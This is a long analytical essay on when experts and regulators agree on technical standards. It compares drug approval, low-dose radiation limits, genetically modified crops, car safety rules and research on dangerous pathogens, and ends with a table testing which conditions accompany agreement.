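Eight years after the 1962 law, a large part of the medical profession still would not give up a drug because one randomised trial contradicted their experience. In 1970 the University Group Diabetes Program reported 26 deaths from heart disease and related causes among 204 patients on tolbutamide, a popular pill that lowers blood sugar, against 10 among 205 on a placebo. Many diabetes specialists attacked the study, and a group of them went to court to stop the FDA from putting a warning on the label. The warning did not appear until 1984. The critics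 had some reasonable statistical objections, and they were questioning this trial rather than trials in general.

Randomised trials remained much less common in surgery than in drug research. Surgeons went to the same medical schools as other doctors and read many of the same journals, but an American surgeon doesn't need the FDA's permission for a new operation. The gap is partly practical, because a sham operation is harder to arrange than a dummy pill and drug companies had more money for trials. It still suggests that persuasion alone would have spread the method more slowly.

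Most likely, a small community of statisticians, pharmacologists and academic doctors agreed first, some of them influenced the law or worked for the regulator, and the law then made companies run many trials. Doctors who trained later entered a profession where trials were normal. This is close to Haas's account of how experts influence policy, but the wider agreement among doctors came largely after the law.

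### One application, separate decisions

Other countries also began to demand evidence of safety and effectiveness, but their requirements differed in detail, so companies often had to repeat some of their studies for another regulator. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States met in Brussels and founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH).

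The ICH starts with a short paper that defines a problem. A working group of experts nominated by regulators and companies then drafts a technical document. Once the members agree that the group has reached consensus, the regulators endorse a draft guideline, and each region consults on it under its own procedures. The experts then revise the text. Only the regulators can adopt the final guideline, and each regulator then puts it into effect in its own region.

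One early guideline calls for companies to test drugs intended for long-term use in about 1,500 people, including at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 people has a particular side effect, the companies can conclude only that it affects fewer than about 3% of patients a year, by a statistical rule called the rule of three. The guideline therefore allows for companies discovering some rarer side effects after approval.

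Other disputes called for a compromise. Japanese regulators had wanted trials in Japanese patients, because people's bodies and medical care can differ between countries. A 1998 guideline lets a company use foreign trials and add a smaller "bridging" study where there is reason to expect a difference. The guideline on control groups allows either placebos or existing drugs and explains what each can prove. For example, if researchers show only that a new drug is about as good as an old one, both may have worked, or neither.

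In 2000 the ICH agreed on the Common Technical Document, a shared format for applications. It has five parts: regional paperwork, summaries, the drug's manufacture and quality, animal and laboratory studies, and human trials. All but the first have a common structure, so a company can send largely the same file to several regulators.

The ICH left the approval decision to each regulator. Governments answer to their own citizens when a drug kills people, and a drug's value depends on which other treatments are available locally. In terms of the bargaining model, repeating the same studies cost everyone money, but regulators lost little by reading the same file and deciding separately. Unlike an airliner, a drug can also have different approved uses and warnings in each country.

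American and European regulators usually make the same decision about a drug. Kashoki and colleagues (2020) compared 107 applications that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency both decided between 2014 and 2016, and found that the agencies agreed on more than 90% of them. When the agencies differed, the most common reason was that they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked. The next most common was that companies had sent them different clinical data. Companies choose which drugs to submit to both agencies, so the rate of agreement might be lower for a random selection of drugs.

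Timing differed more. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that for drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, the FDA's first review took a median of 303 days and the European agency's 366. Of 190 drugs that both the United States and Europe approved, the United States approved 121 first.

### Approving a drug before the proof

During the AIDS epidemic, patients and their supporters argued that people would die waiting for trials to finish. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company seek approval using a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test or the size of a tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit patients would notice. The company normally has to confirm that benefit in a later trial. The FDA says its usual standard of evidence still applies, but the company only has to prove an effect on the surrogate before approval.

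The leukaemia drug imatinib is the best example in favour of relying on surrogate measures. The FDA approved it in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts, and deaths from the disease later fell sharply across the United States.

Biogen ran two large trials of the same design for its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, and stopped both in March 2019 because they seemed bound to fail. It then analysed further data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, the high dose brought no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether it was reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes.

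In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through its accelerated route. It reasoned that the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and that this was reasonably likely to slow the disease. Three advisers resigned. That December, the European agency's committee considered the same trials and recommended refusal, citing the conflicting results and the unproven link between removing amyloid and helping patients.

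A related drug, lecanemab, later modestly slowed patients' decline in a trial of nearly 1,800 people. That made the FDA's reliance on amyloid look more reasonable, but it couldn't show whether aducanumab helped anyone. In 2022 Congress strengthened the FDA's power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before an accelerated approval. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would abandon aducanumab.

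### One trial or two?

For decades, the FDA generally read the plural "investigations" in the 1962 law as meaning at least two trials. Researchers conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will look effective in one trial. For it to pass two independent trials, it has to be lucky twice:

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000.

In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence". In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) found that from 2017 new drugs most often had one supporting study, and thought this raised concerns about the strength of the evidence.

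In February 2026 two senior officials, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would by default expect one pivotal trial, meaning a main trial designed to support approval, plus confirmatory evidence. This had been the exception. They accepted the statistical argument for two trials but said it mattered most when companies tested substances they barely understood. Developers now usually know how a drug is supposed to work, they argued, and can check whether it affects its target. They added that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and may take years, and that a second trial doesn't fix a bad design.

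The strength of this argument depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If each drug must pass one trial, 90 working drugs and about 23 useless ones pass, so about a fifth of those that pass are useless. If each must pass two, 81 working drugs and about one useless one pass. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, a single trial passes 450 working drugs and about 13 useless ones, so fewer than 3% of those that pass are useless. Prasad and Makary in effect believed that drug development had moved towards this last case, in which many more of the drugs tested work. They kept the option of asking for more trials when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the trial measured a surrogate.

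Aducanumab is a difficult case for requiring only one trial by default, because its developers had a detailed theory of how it worked. If Biogen had run only the trial with the favorable result, nobody would have seen the contradictory result from the other.

In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials said they were worried about how the agency had made and announced the policy. Prasad left the FDA at the end of April and Makary in May. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that two of their earlier articles were not statements of policy. BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking* does not list the one-trial article as one of the two.

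The FDA had meanwhile issued its revised draft guidance in June. In it, the agency treats one trial with confirmatory evidence as a normal route to approval and describes two versions. In the first, the confirmatory evidence is strong, typically from controlled trials of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs. In the second, the trial has to be "highly persuasive" and show a result that matters to patients, such as survival. The early research that justified the trial may then be enough to confirm it. The FDA warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient for a single trial if there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work. Companies can still submit two or more trials.

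The draft does not make a single trial the default, as Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) pointed out. However, the health department that oversees the FDA said that one good trial with confirmatory evidence would "generally be sufficient" in many cases. Comments on the draft closed on 22 September 2026. The guidance won't bind the FDA or companies even when final. Under the draft, a company planning to rely on a single trial should discuss this with the agency before starting it.

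## When have experts failed to settle on one standard?

Researchers have argued for decades about whether small doses of radiation cause cancer, and they can't settle the question with a bigger study because they would need to follow millions of people. Governments adopted a common way of setting radiation limits anyway. They had more trouble agreeing on standards for genetically modified crops, cars and research on dangerous pathogens, though for different reasons.

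### Low-dose radiation

Experts agree that large doses of radiation cause cancer. Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, whose cancer risk increased in proportion to their dose at doses above about 100 millisieverts (mSv). Experts disagree about smaller doses. Americans receive about 6 mSv a year on average, roughly half from natural sources and half from medical scans. A nuclear plant is allowed to add at most 1 mSv a year to the dose of anyone outside it.

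The linear no-threshold model extends the line from the high doses down to zero:

extra cancer risk = constant × dose

In a linear model, a tenth of the dose carries a tenth of the risk, and no dose is completely safe. In a threshold model, doses below some level do no harm. Supporters of hormesis think small doses protect people against cancer. A few researchers have argued that small doses are more harmful than the linear model implies.

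Biologists have arguments on both sides. A single track of radiation through a cell can break its DNA in ways that the cell repairs badly. Halving the dose halves the number of tracks but doesn't make any one track less dangerous, which favours a straight-line relationship between dose and risk. Critics reply that cells repair a lot of damage and destroy many of the cells they can't repair, especially when the dose is spread over years.

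Counting cancers doesn't settle whether the linear model, in which added risk is proportional to dose, holds at low doses of radiation. Suppose that 100 mSv raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.5%, which is close to the usual estimate. On the linear model, 10 mSv raises it to 20.05%. If 100,000 people each received 10 mSv, about 50 more of them would die of cancer, on top of the 20,000 expected anyway. The number of cancer deaths in a group that size can easily vary by more than 100 through chance. To have just a 50% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need to follow about 5 million exposed people and 5 million unexposed people until they all died. At 100 mSv they would need only about 50,000 in each group, because the number required rises a hundredfold each time the dose falls tenfold.

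A small difference in smoking rates could distort the results of even a study of 10 million people. If smoking adds 10 percentage points to the risk of dying of cancer, and 20.5% of the exposed group smoke compared with 20% of the unexposed group, smoking alone would produce the same gap in cancer deaths as the radiation.

Small studies would therefore be likely to find no harm at low doses whether or not the linear model is true. This weakens the case that researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear laboratory, made in July 2025. According to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), they stressed that studies had generally not found statistically significant harm below 100 mSv when people received the dose slowly. Extra cases of leukaemia are easier to detect because the disease is rare. A 2015 study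 of over 308,000 nuclear workers in three countries found that deaths from leukaemia rose with the workers' accumulated doses, which were small.

Regulators have used the linear model since the late 1950s without claiming to know that it is true. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021) that it uses the model only as a basis for its rules, not to assess the actual risk of low doses. The International Atomic Energy Agency also bases its standards on the model, although it calls the model "probably not provable" at low doses. In 2005 two French academies doubted that the model was a valid way to estimate cancers from low doses, but thought it could be useful for making rules about doses above 10 mSv. This is close to what Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement.

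The linear no-threshold model is also convenient. If risk is proportional to dose, one more millisievert adds the same risk for everybody, so a regulator can limit a power plant's emissions without knowing how many medical scans people nearby have had. If there were a threshold, the same millisievert might be harmless to one person but push another person's total dose above it.

Countries that shared the model still set different limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose advice most countries follow, recommended cutting the limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its limit at 50.

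In 2015 two individuals and a group of scientists separately petitioned the NRC to drop the linear model, mostly arguing that low doses might be good for people. They wanted the public's limit raised to match the workers'. The NRC refused in 2021, after several federal agencies and the main advisory bodies had backed the model. President Trump reopened the question in May 2025 with an executive order on nuclear regulation that aimed to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The order directed the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and the principle that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). AIP, an association of physics societies, reported that the order criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

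The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*, published in July 2026, proposes keeping the linear model because the agency found no scientific consensus on a threshold and no alternative ready for use in regulation. It cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. But the proposal would replace ALARA with specific duties for operators once doses reached stated levels below the limits. The ordinary limits would stay, though some workers could exceed the annual limit if their total over several years stayed low enough, and operators could apply for higher public limits case by case.

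The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule to drive as slowly as is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that without ALARA, companies would lose their incentive to keep protecting people once doses are below the limits. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes both men and reports that the change could take effect early in 2027. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

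The agency complains that operators never know when they have done enough to reduce doses, and often spend more on it than is worthwhile under the agency's own guidance. It doesn't claim to have discovered that low doses are safer than it thought. The complaint may be right, but in its draft analysis the agency estimates that the industry would save only about $9.5 million a year, not counting benefits it couldn't quantify.

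The Union of Concerned Scientists opposes the proposal and accuses the NRC of bending to political pressure, but it acknowledges in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the agency confirmed the science behind the linear model. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants more reactors, also supported keeping the model, as McGuire wrote in introducing the group's comments. The NRC may also have had a legal motive. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) notes that the rule is easier to defend in court because the agency had reached the same conclusion in 2021 and little new evidence had appeared since.

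Experts disagree about whether low-dose radiation is harmful. For decades they worked around this by agreeing on what to assume, but that did not settle how much money to spend on avoiding a harm that may not exist.

### Genetically modified crops

Laws on genetically modified crops differed much more between Europe and the United States than the official scientific advice did. Scientists in both places largely agreed on the facts. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years and concluded that biotechnology was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. In 2016 a committee of the American National Academies found no good evidence that foods from the crops on sale were less safe to eat than other foods. Some scientists disagreed, and the crops' effects on weeds, insects and farming remained more controversial.

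In 1986 the United States decided to regulate genetically modified crops under existing laws, based on each product's characteristics and intended use. For example, the agency that regulates pesticides oversees crops that make their own insecticide. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat foods from modified plants like other foods, and it invited companies to consult it before selling them. A developer who adds a drought-tolerance gene to maize therefore has to answer roughly the same questions as the developer of any other new maize.

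In 1990 the European Community began regulating organisms based on whether they had been genetically modified. Under that law and the ones that replaced it, anyone who wants to grow or sell a genetically modified organism needs authorisation first. The applicant submits a risk assessment, European scientists review it, and governments then vote. Later laws also required labels and records tracing products from the farm to the shop. In the terms of the bridge example, the American default is closer to permissive and the European one is restrictive.

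When regulators judge a plant by the technique used to make it, two plants with the same mutation can face completely different rules. Breeders have long exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which cause random mutations, and kept the plants they liked. European law exempts those plants because people have used the method safely for a long time. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that plants made by newer gene-editing methods had no such exemption.

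In the late 1990s, Europe stopped approving new genetically modified crops. Several governments had said they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The public had also recently learned that "mad cow disease" could infect people, after officials assured them that beef was safe. The United States, Canada and Argentina, whose farmers were losing sales, took Europe to the World Trade Organization in 2003.

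The organisation's panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had in effect imposed a moratorium between 1999 and 2003, causing "undue delay" in handling applications. It also ruled against bans that six European countries had imposed on crops already approved for the whole bloc. Trade law allows temporary precautions when the scientific evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment, but the panel didn't accept that this was the case, because Europe's own scientific committees had assessed these crops and found no reason for the bans.

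Europe lost the 2006 World Trade Organization case over its approvals of genetically modified crops, but it could keep its approval system. The ruling did not decide whether the crops were safe or whether Europe could require approval before sale. Officials had to process applications in reasonable time, but governments still disagreed. Their votes usually produced no clear majority for or against, so the European Commission made the decision itself.

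In 2015 the European Union let each country ban the cultivation of an approved genetically modified crop on its own territory. Countries could cite reasons such as farm policy, land use and social or economic effects, but they could not simply contradict the European assessment of health and environmental risks. More than half the member states used the new power in at least part of their territory. Many of them kept importing genetically modified soya for animal feed, which suggests they did not think the crops were poisonous.

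Europe has now moved partway towards judging the product. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament voted 431 to 201 to adopt a law on "new genomic techniques", which include gene editing, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*. The Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes two categories of plant. NGT-1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Plants with more complex changes are NGT-2 and stay under the old rules.

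The technique still matters. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels, bans in organic*, organic farmers may not use plants from either category, and seed bags must carry an NGT-1 label. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or make their own insecticide can't enter the lighter category, however small the genetic change. The law will apply two years after it enters into force.

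The debate over the law was only partly about safety. Organic farming groups warned that patents would give a few companies control over Europe's seeds, an objection that more toxicology research would not address. Parliament rejected amendments that would have restricted those patents.

Europe and America disagreed mainly about how much risk is acceptable and whether a safety regulator should consider anything besides risk. The disagreement lasted partly because both could manage without a common standard. Each has a large home market, and American growers could sell their maize outside Europe.

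### Cars

A car built for Germany usually can't be sold new in the United States without changes, though agreeing on one standard for car safety should have been easier. Engineers in Detroit and Stuttgart crash cars into barriers, measure the forces on dummies and read the same journals, and hardly anyone objects to seat belts on ethical grounds.

Under a 1966 American law, manufacturers certify their own cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards but doesn't approve models before they go on sale. It buys some cars from dealers to test and can order a recall if they fail. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, a government authority must approve each type of car or component before sale, usually after an independent laboratory has tested a sample. The authority also checks that the factory keeps building to the approved design. Other countries that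 apply the same UN regulation must then accept the approval. The agreement began in Europe. Japan, South Korea and Australia later joined, but the United States did not.

The two systems need differently written rules. An American manufacturer has to know in advance whether its car complies, so the 1966 law requires standards to be stated in objective terms. UN regulations can leave some matters to the judgement of the approving authority, because the manufacturer gets an answer before it starts selling. NHTSA therefore can't always copy a UN regulation, even if its engineers think the regulation is good. It also has to show that each new standard is practicable and meets a need for safety, so it can't adopt one just to match Europe.

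Some standards still differ even though the conditions that led to the difference have changed. When the United States decided in 1984 to require automatic protection in a crash, only about one American in seven wore a seat belt. The American standard therefore tested whether a car protected people without belts, and carmakers had to design airbags to catch them. European engineers designed airbags to work with a belt. About nine in ten Americans now wear belts, but American law still requires a test with unbelted dummies.

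Past investment by carmakers makes such differences harder to remove. A company that has designed its airbags, lights and body structure for one market has already paid for the tools and tests. Changing the rules would mean paying again, and might let in competitors who had stayed out because of the expense of redesigning their cars. The largest companies build cars in both regions and design them for local buyers anyway, so the cost of separate rules is a nuisance on the cars they export but doesn't keep them out of a market. In the bargaining model, m is high for both sides.

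In 1998 the United States, Europe and Japan signed a second agreement, under which countries write global technical regulations together. They adopt these by consensus, but a country that votes for one only has to begin its own process for making it law, and can still decide against it. The results have been better where there were few existing rules to replace. In 2007 the United States issued a standard for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Countries adopted a similar global regulation in 2008, and Europe then made the system compulsory. Countries also adopted a global regulation in 2008 to protect pedestrians hit by a car's bonnet. Europe already had such rules, but NHTSA did not propose an American version until September 2024.

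Road death rates don't directly show whether cars are safer under the American or the European system. In 2023 about 12 in every 100,000 Americans died on the roads, compared with fewer than 5 in the European Union, but Americans drive further, and their speeds, roads and vehicles also differ. Carol Flannagan and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and Chalmers University in Sweden, tried to isolate the effect of the cars. They built statistical models of serious injury from detailed crash records in America and Europe, then applied both models to the same set of crashes.

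| Estimated risk of serious injury or death, in typical American crashes | American-standard vehicles | European-standard vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Front and side crashes | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Rollovers | 7.1% | 12.8% |

The European-standard vehicles probably did better in front and side crashes, and the American-standard ones in rollovers, but the uncertainty was large. The models compared whole fleets, so they couldn't separate the effect of the law from that of consumer crash-test ratings or the kinds of car people bought. American car makers, who wanted trade negotiators to treat the two sets of rules as equivalent, paid for the work. The results didn't support the claim that the rules were equivalent for each kind of crash, or that either set was better overall.

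In August 2025 the United States and the European Union said they intended to recognise each other's car standards. European safety groups objected that this could bring in large pickup trucks that had never met European rules on protecting pedestrians. The groups were asking for the proof of equal safety that the Michigan study had failed to find.

Car regulators have not agreed on the legal rule. They share most of the methods and many of the facts, and their ideas of acceptable risk differ only in minor ways, for instance over how much to protect pedestrians or people who won't wear a seat belt. Better crash data would help them compare their rules, but someone would still have to pay for the move to a common one.

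### Research on dangerous pathogens

Biologists have twice had to decide whether to limit their own experiments. The first time, they agreed on rules within about two years. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest work.

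About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They had no measurements of the danger, and some eminent scientists, including James Watson, opposed restrictions. The participants still agreed to match the precautions to a rough estimate of each experiment's risk. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets, special ventilation and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to postpone a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976.

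The guidelines applied only to federally funded research, and the biologists had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Agreement was easier because the scope was narrow and because scientists could test their fears. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria almost never infected mice with it. NIH relaxed the guidelines from 1978 as such results came in.

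The second dispute began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters thought such "gain-of-function" experiments would show which mutations to watch for in nature and help with vaccines. Critics thought there were safer ways to learn most of this, and that an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

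The 1975 solution of using weakened bacteria would not work here. Berg's colleagues wanted to study genes, and they could do that just as well in bacteria that died outside the laboratory. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to know whether a dangerous virus could become easier to catch, so making the virus harmless would have defeated the purpose.

Experts also disagreed about how to calculate the risk. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, used records of past laboratory infections to estimate that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier objected that those records came from laboratories with weaker precautions. After allowing for the safeguards in his own, he calculated that an escape leading to further spread would happen less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is at least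 3 million times lower than theirs. He reached it by multiplying the effects of several precautions, as General Electric did when it claimed that its reactors would almost never fail to shut down. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also has a weakness, because it treats a modern flu laboratory like an average one from the past.

The American government paused funding for many of these experiments on flu, SARS and MERS in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and other pathogens at federal laboratories. It commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, which found hardly any good data on human error in laboratories. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and set up a panel to review proposals one at a time, but the panel reviewed only a handful. The COVID-19 pandemic then made the dispute much more bitter, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory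 in Wuhan.

Officials wrote a stricter policy in 2024, but just before it was to take effect in May 2025, President Trump ordered them to replace it within 120 days. He also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". The new policy took more than a year. It is dated 20 July 2026, and NIH released it eight days later.

The policy described in Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is meant to make any biological agent more harmful in certain ways, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if "significant negative societal consequences" could follow. The listed changes include spreading more easily and resisting treatment. Earlier rules relied mainly on lists of named pathogens. If it is unclear whether the ban covers an experiment, the work may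 still be funded after reviews by the researcher's institution, the funding agency and an independent federal body. Institutions must check all their life sciences research against the new definitions, and those that break the rules can lose funding for up to five years.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against such experiments, welcomed the change. He noted that the bird flu work of Fouchier and Kawaoka would now be off limits, and he liked the case-by-case review because no list could anticipate everything scientists might try. Other scientists were less happy. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), from the Society of Environmental Journalists, points to a news report in which even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would make the rules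 harder to follow.

Their worry is reasonable, since a reviewer has to decide whether an experiment carries a "substantial risk", and experts never agreed on how to estimate that risk. So they couldn't settle how risky an experiment was, and they also disagreed about how much danger the possible benefits would justify. The biologists at Asilomar couldn't calculate the risk either, but they had precautions that let most of the work continue while they found out. The 2026 policy gives agencies up to 120 days to explain how they will apply it.

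## Which conditions recur, and did they cause the agreement?

The biologists at Asilomar agreed on rules before anyone had measured the danger. Car regulators in America and Europe can count crashes and share most of their test methods, but still have two sets of rules. So good evidence can't fully explain agreement. Eight conditions appear often enough in the histories of aviation, nuclear power, medicines and the less successful cases to be plausible causes.

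A harm is countable if it happens often enough to measure. A regulator can close a question if its decision binds everyone in its territory, even while experts still disagree. Working groups count only if they kept meeting and included people from the rival camps. Medicines have two rows because the United States began to require controlled trials decades before regulators agreed on a common format for applications. The scores cover only the years of the dispute, and a historian could reasonably score several of them one step higher or lower.

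| Case | What people agreed on | Countable harm | Accepted method | Focusing event | Regulator able to close the question | Commercial gain from one rule | Working groups with rival camps | Narrow scope | Procedure for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system failures | Methods, risk limit, nearly all of the rule | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American reactors | Methods, some facts | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
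| Medicines: controlled trials | Methods, then the rule | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Medicines: common application file | Format of the evidence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low-dose radiation | An assumption for setting limits | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Genetically modified crops | Most facts | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
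| Cars | Methods, many facts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | The rule | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | Very little | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |

### Testing each condition

A condition is necessary if agreement never happens without it, and sufficient if agreement always follows from it. One counterexample defeats either claim.

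| Condition | Agreement without it | No common rule despite it |
|---|---|---|
| Countable harm | Recombinant DNA | Cars |
| Accepted method | Recombinant DNA, low-dose radiation | Cars, modified crops |
| Focusing event | Recombinant DNA, application file | Pathogen research |
| Regulator able to close the question | Recombinant DNA, where scientists agreed first | Cars |
| Commercial gain from one rule | Controlled trials | Modified crops, though exporters were losing sales |
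| Working groups with rival camps | Controlled trials | Cars |
| Narrow scope | No clear example | Cars |
| Procedure for revision | No example | Cars |

None of the eight conditions is sufficient, and only a narrow scope and a procedure for revision could still be necessary. Almost any modern regulation can be amended, so a revision procedure hardly distinguishes one case from another. It probably mattered most at Asilomar, where scientists could accept strict precautions because they expected to relax them as results came in. It is harder to judge whether a narrow scope helped cause agreement, because people tend to describe an agreement by whatever they managed to agree on. But the Asilomar organisers narrowed their agenda before the meeting, so there the narrow scope came before the agreement.

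Causes usually work in combination, so it helps to compare cases that are alike in most respects. The common application file for medicines and the rules for cars score the same on every condition except commercial gain. A common file saved drug companies money, whereas a common standard would have added costs for carmakers. The drug regulators also attempted less, because each kept its own approval decision, while a common car standard would have required one side to give up its rules.

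The disputes over recombinant DNA and pathogen research both began with biologists who couldn't calculate the risk of their own experiments. Only pathogen research had accidents that drew attention to the danger, yet that dispute stayed unresolved. Berg's colleagues could carry on working because they had weakened bacteria, which had no equivalent in the flu research. The eight conditions don't include a precaution that both sides can accept, but this may have mattered more at Asilomar than any of them.

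### Does it take a disaster?

Agreement doesn't require a disaster. Biologists agreed to restrict recombinant DNA before it had hurt anyone. American aviation companies asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because frequent crashes were frightening away customers, but no single disaster prompted the request.

When a disaster came shortly before a new rule, as with thalidomide and Three Mile Island, specialists had usually already worked out the remedy. The disaster could still greatly affect the timing, since Senator Kefauver's drug bill might well have failed without thalidomide. If no acceptable remedy is ready, a disaster can make agreement harder. COVID-19 made the argument over pathogen research more bitter, and mad cow disease made Europeans less willing to believe officials about an unrelated kind of food.

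### Does it take a scientific consensus?

Most scientists agreed that the genetically modified crops on sale were safe to eat, but Europe and America still wrote different laws. For low-dose radiation, governments adopted a common assumption even though scientists continued to disagree about whether it was true.

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller distinguishes accepting a claim from believing it is true. People accept a claim when they take it for granted in their reasoning, and they may do so only because it serves a goal. American nuclear regulators accept the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk in this sense.

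However, Miller cites John Beatty's study of a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on radiation, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public couldn't cope with uncertainty. Officials in the 1950s may therefore have overestimated how much the scientists agreed. The linear model has since survived decades of open dispute, which shows that a rule can last without a consensus on the facts. But governments might not have adopted the model so readily if they had known about the dispute from the start.

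### Who pays for the evidence

The default rule, which settles what the law permits while experts disagree, isn't in the table because it works through the other conditions, especially the supply of evidence. Suppose a product would earn its maker $100 million, a convincing safety test costs $20 million, and the product has a 70% chance of passing. If it fails, the maker can't sell it. Leaving aside lawsuits and any customers that a good result might attract, the expected profit from testing is

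0.7 × $100 million − $20 million = $50 million

under either default. With a restrictive default, a maker who doesn't test earns nothing, so testing is the better choice. With a permissive default, a maker who doesn't test keeps selling and earns $100 million, so testing is a mistake. The test is the same in both cases, and only the reward for not knowing has changed.

A restrictive default also affects which test the maker chooses. A company may waste $20 million on a study that leaves half the regulator's advisers unconvinced, so a sensible one finds out beforehand what evidence would convince the sceptics. A default can therefore bring rival camps together by giving someone who can pay for studies a reason to produce evidence that all of them will accept.

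American law provides something close to an experiment, because the FDA oversees drugs under one default and dietary supplements under the other. Denham explains in *Dietary Supplements* that since 1994, companies have been able to sell supplements without submitting proof that they are safe or effective, and the FDA has to offer evidence that a supplement is hazardous to remove it on those grounds. Most Americans assume that the FDA reviews supplements before they go on sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (2014). David Kessler, who ran the agency when the 1994 law passed, told Sports Illustrated in *The FDA's Burden* (2009) that the law "shifted the burden" of proof to the regulator.

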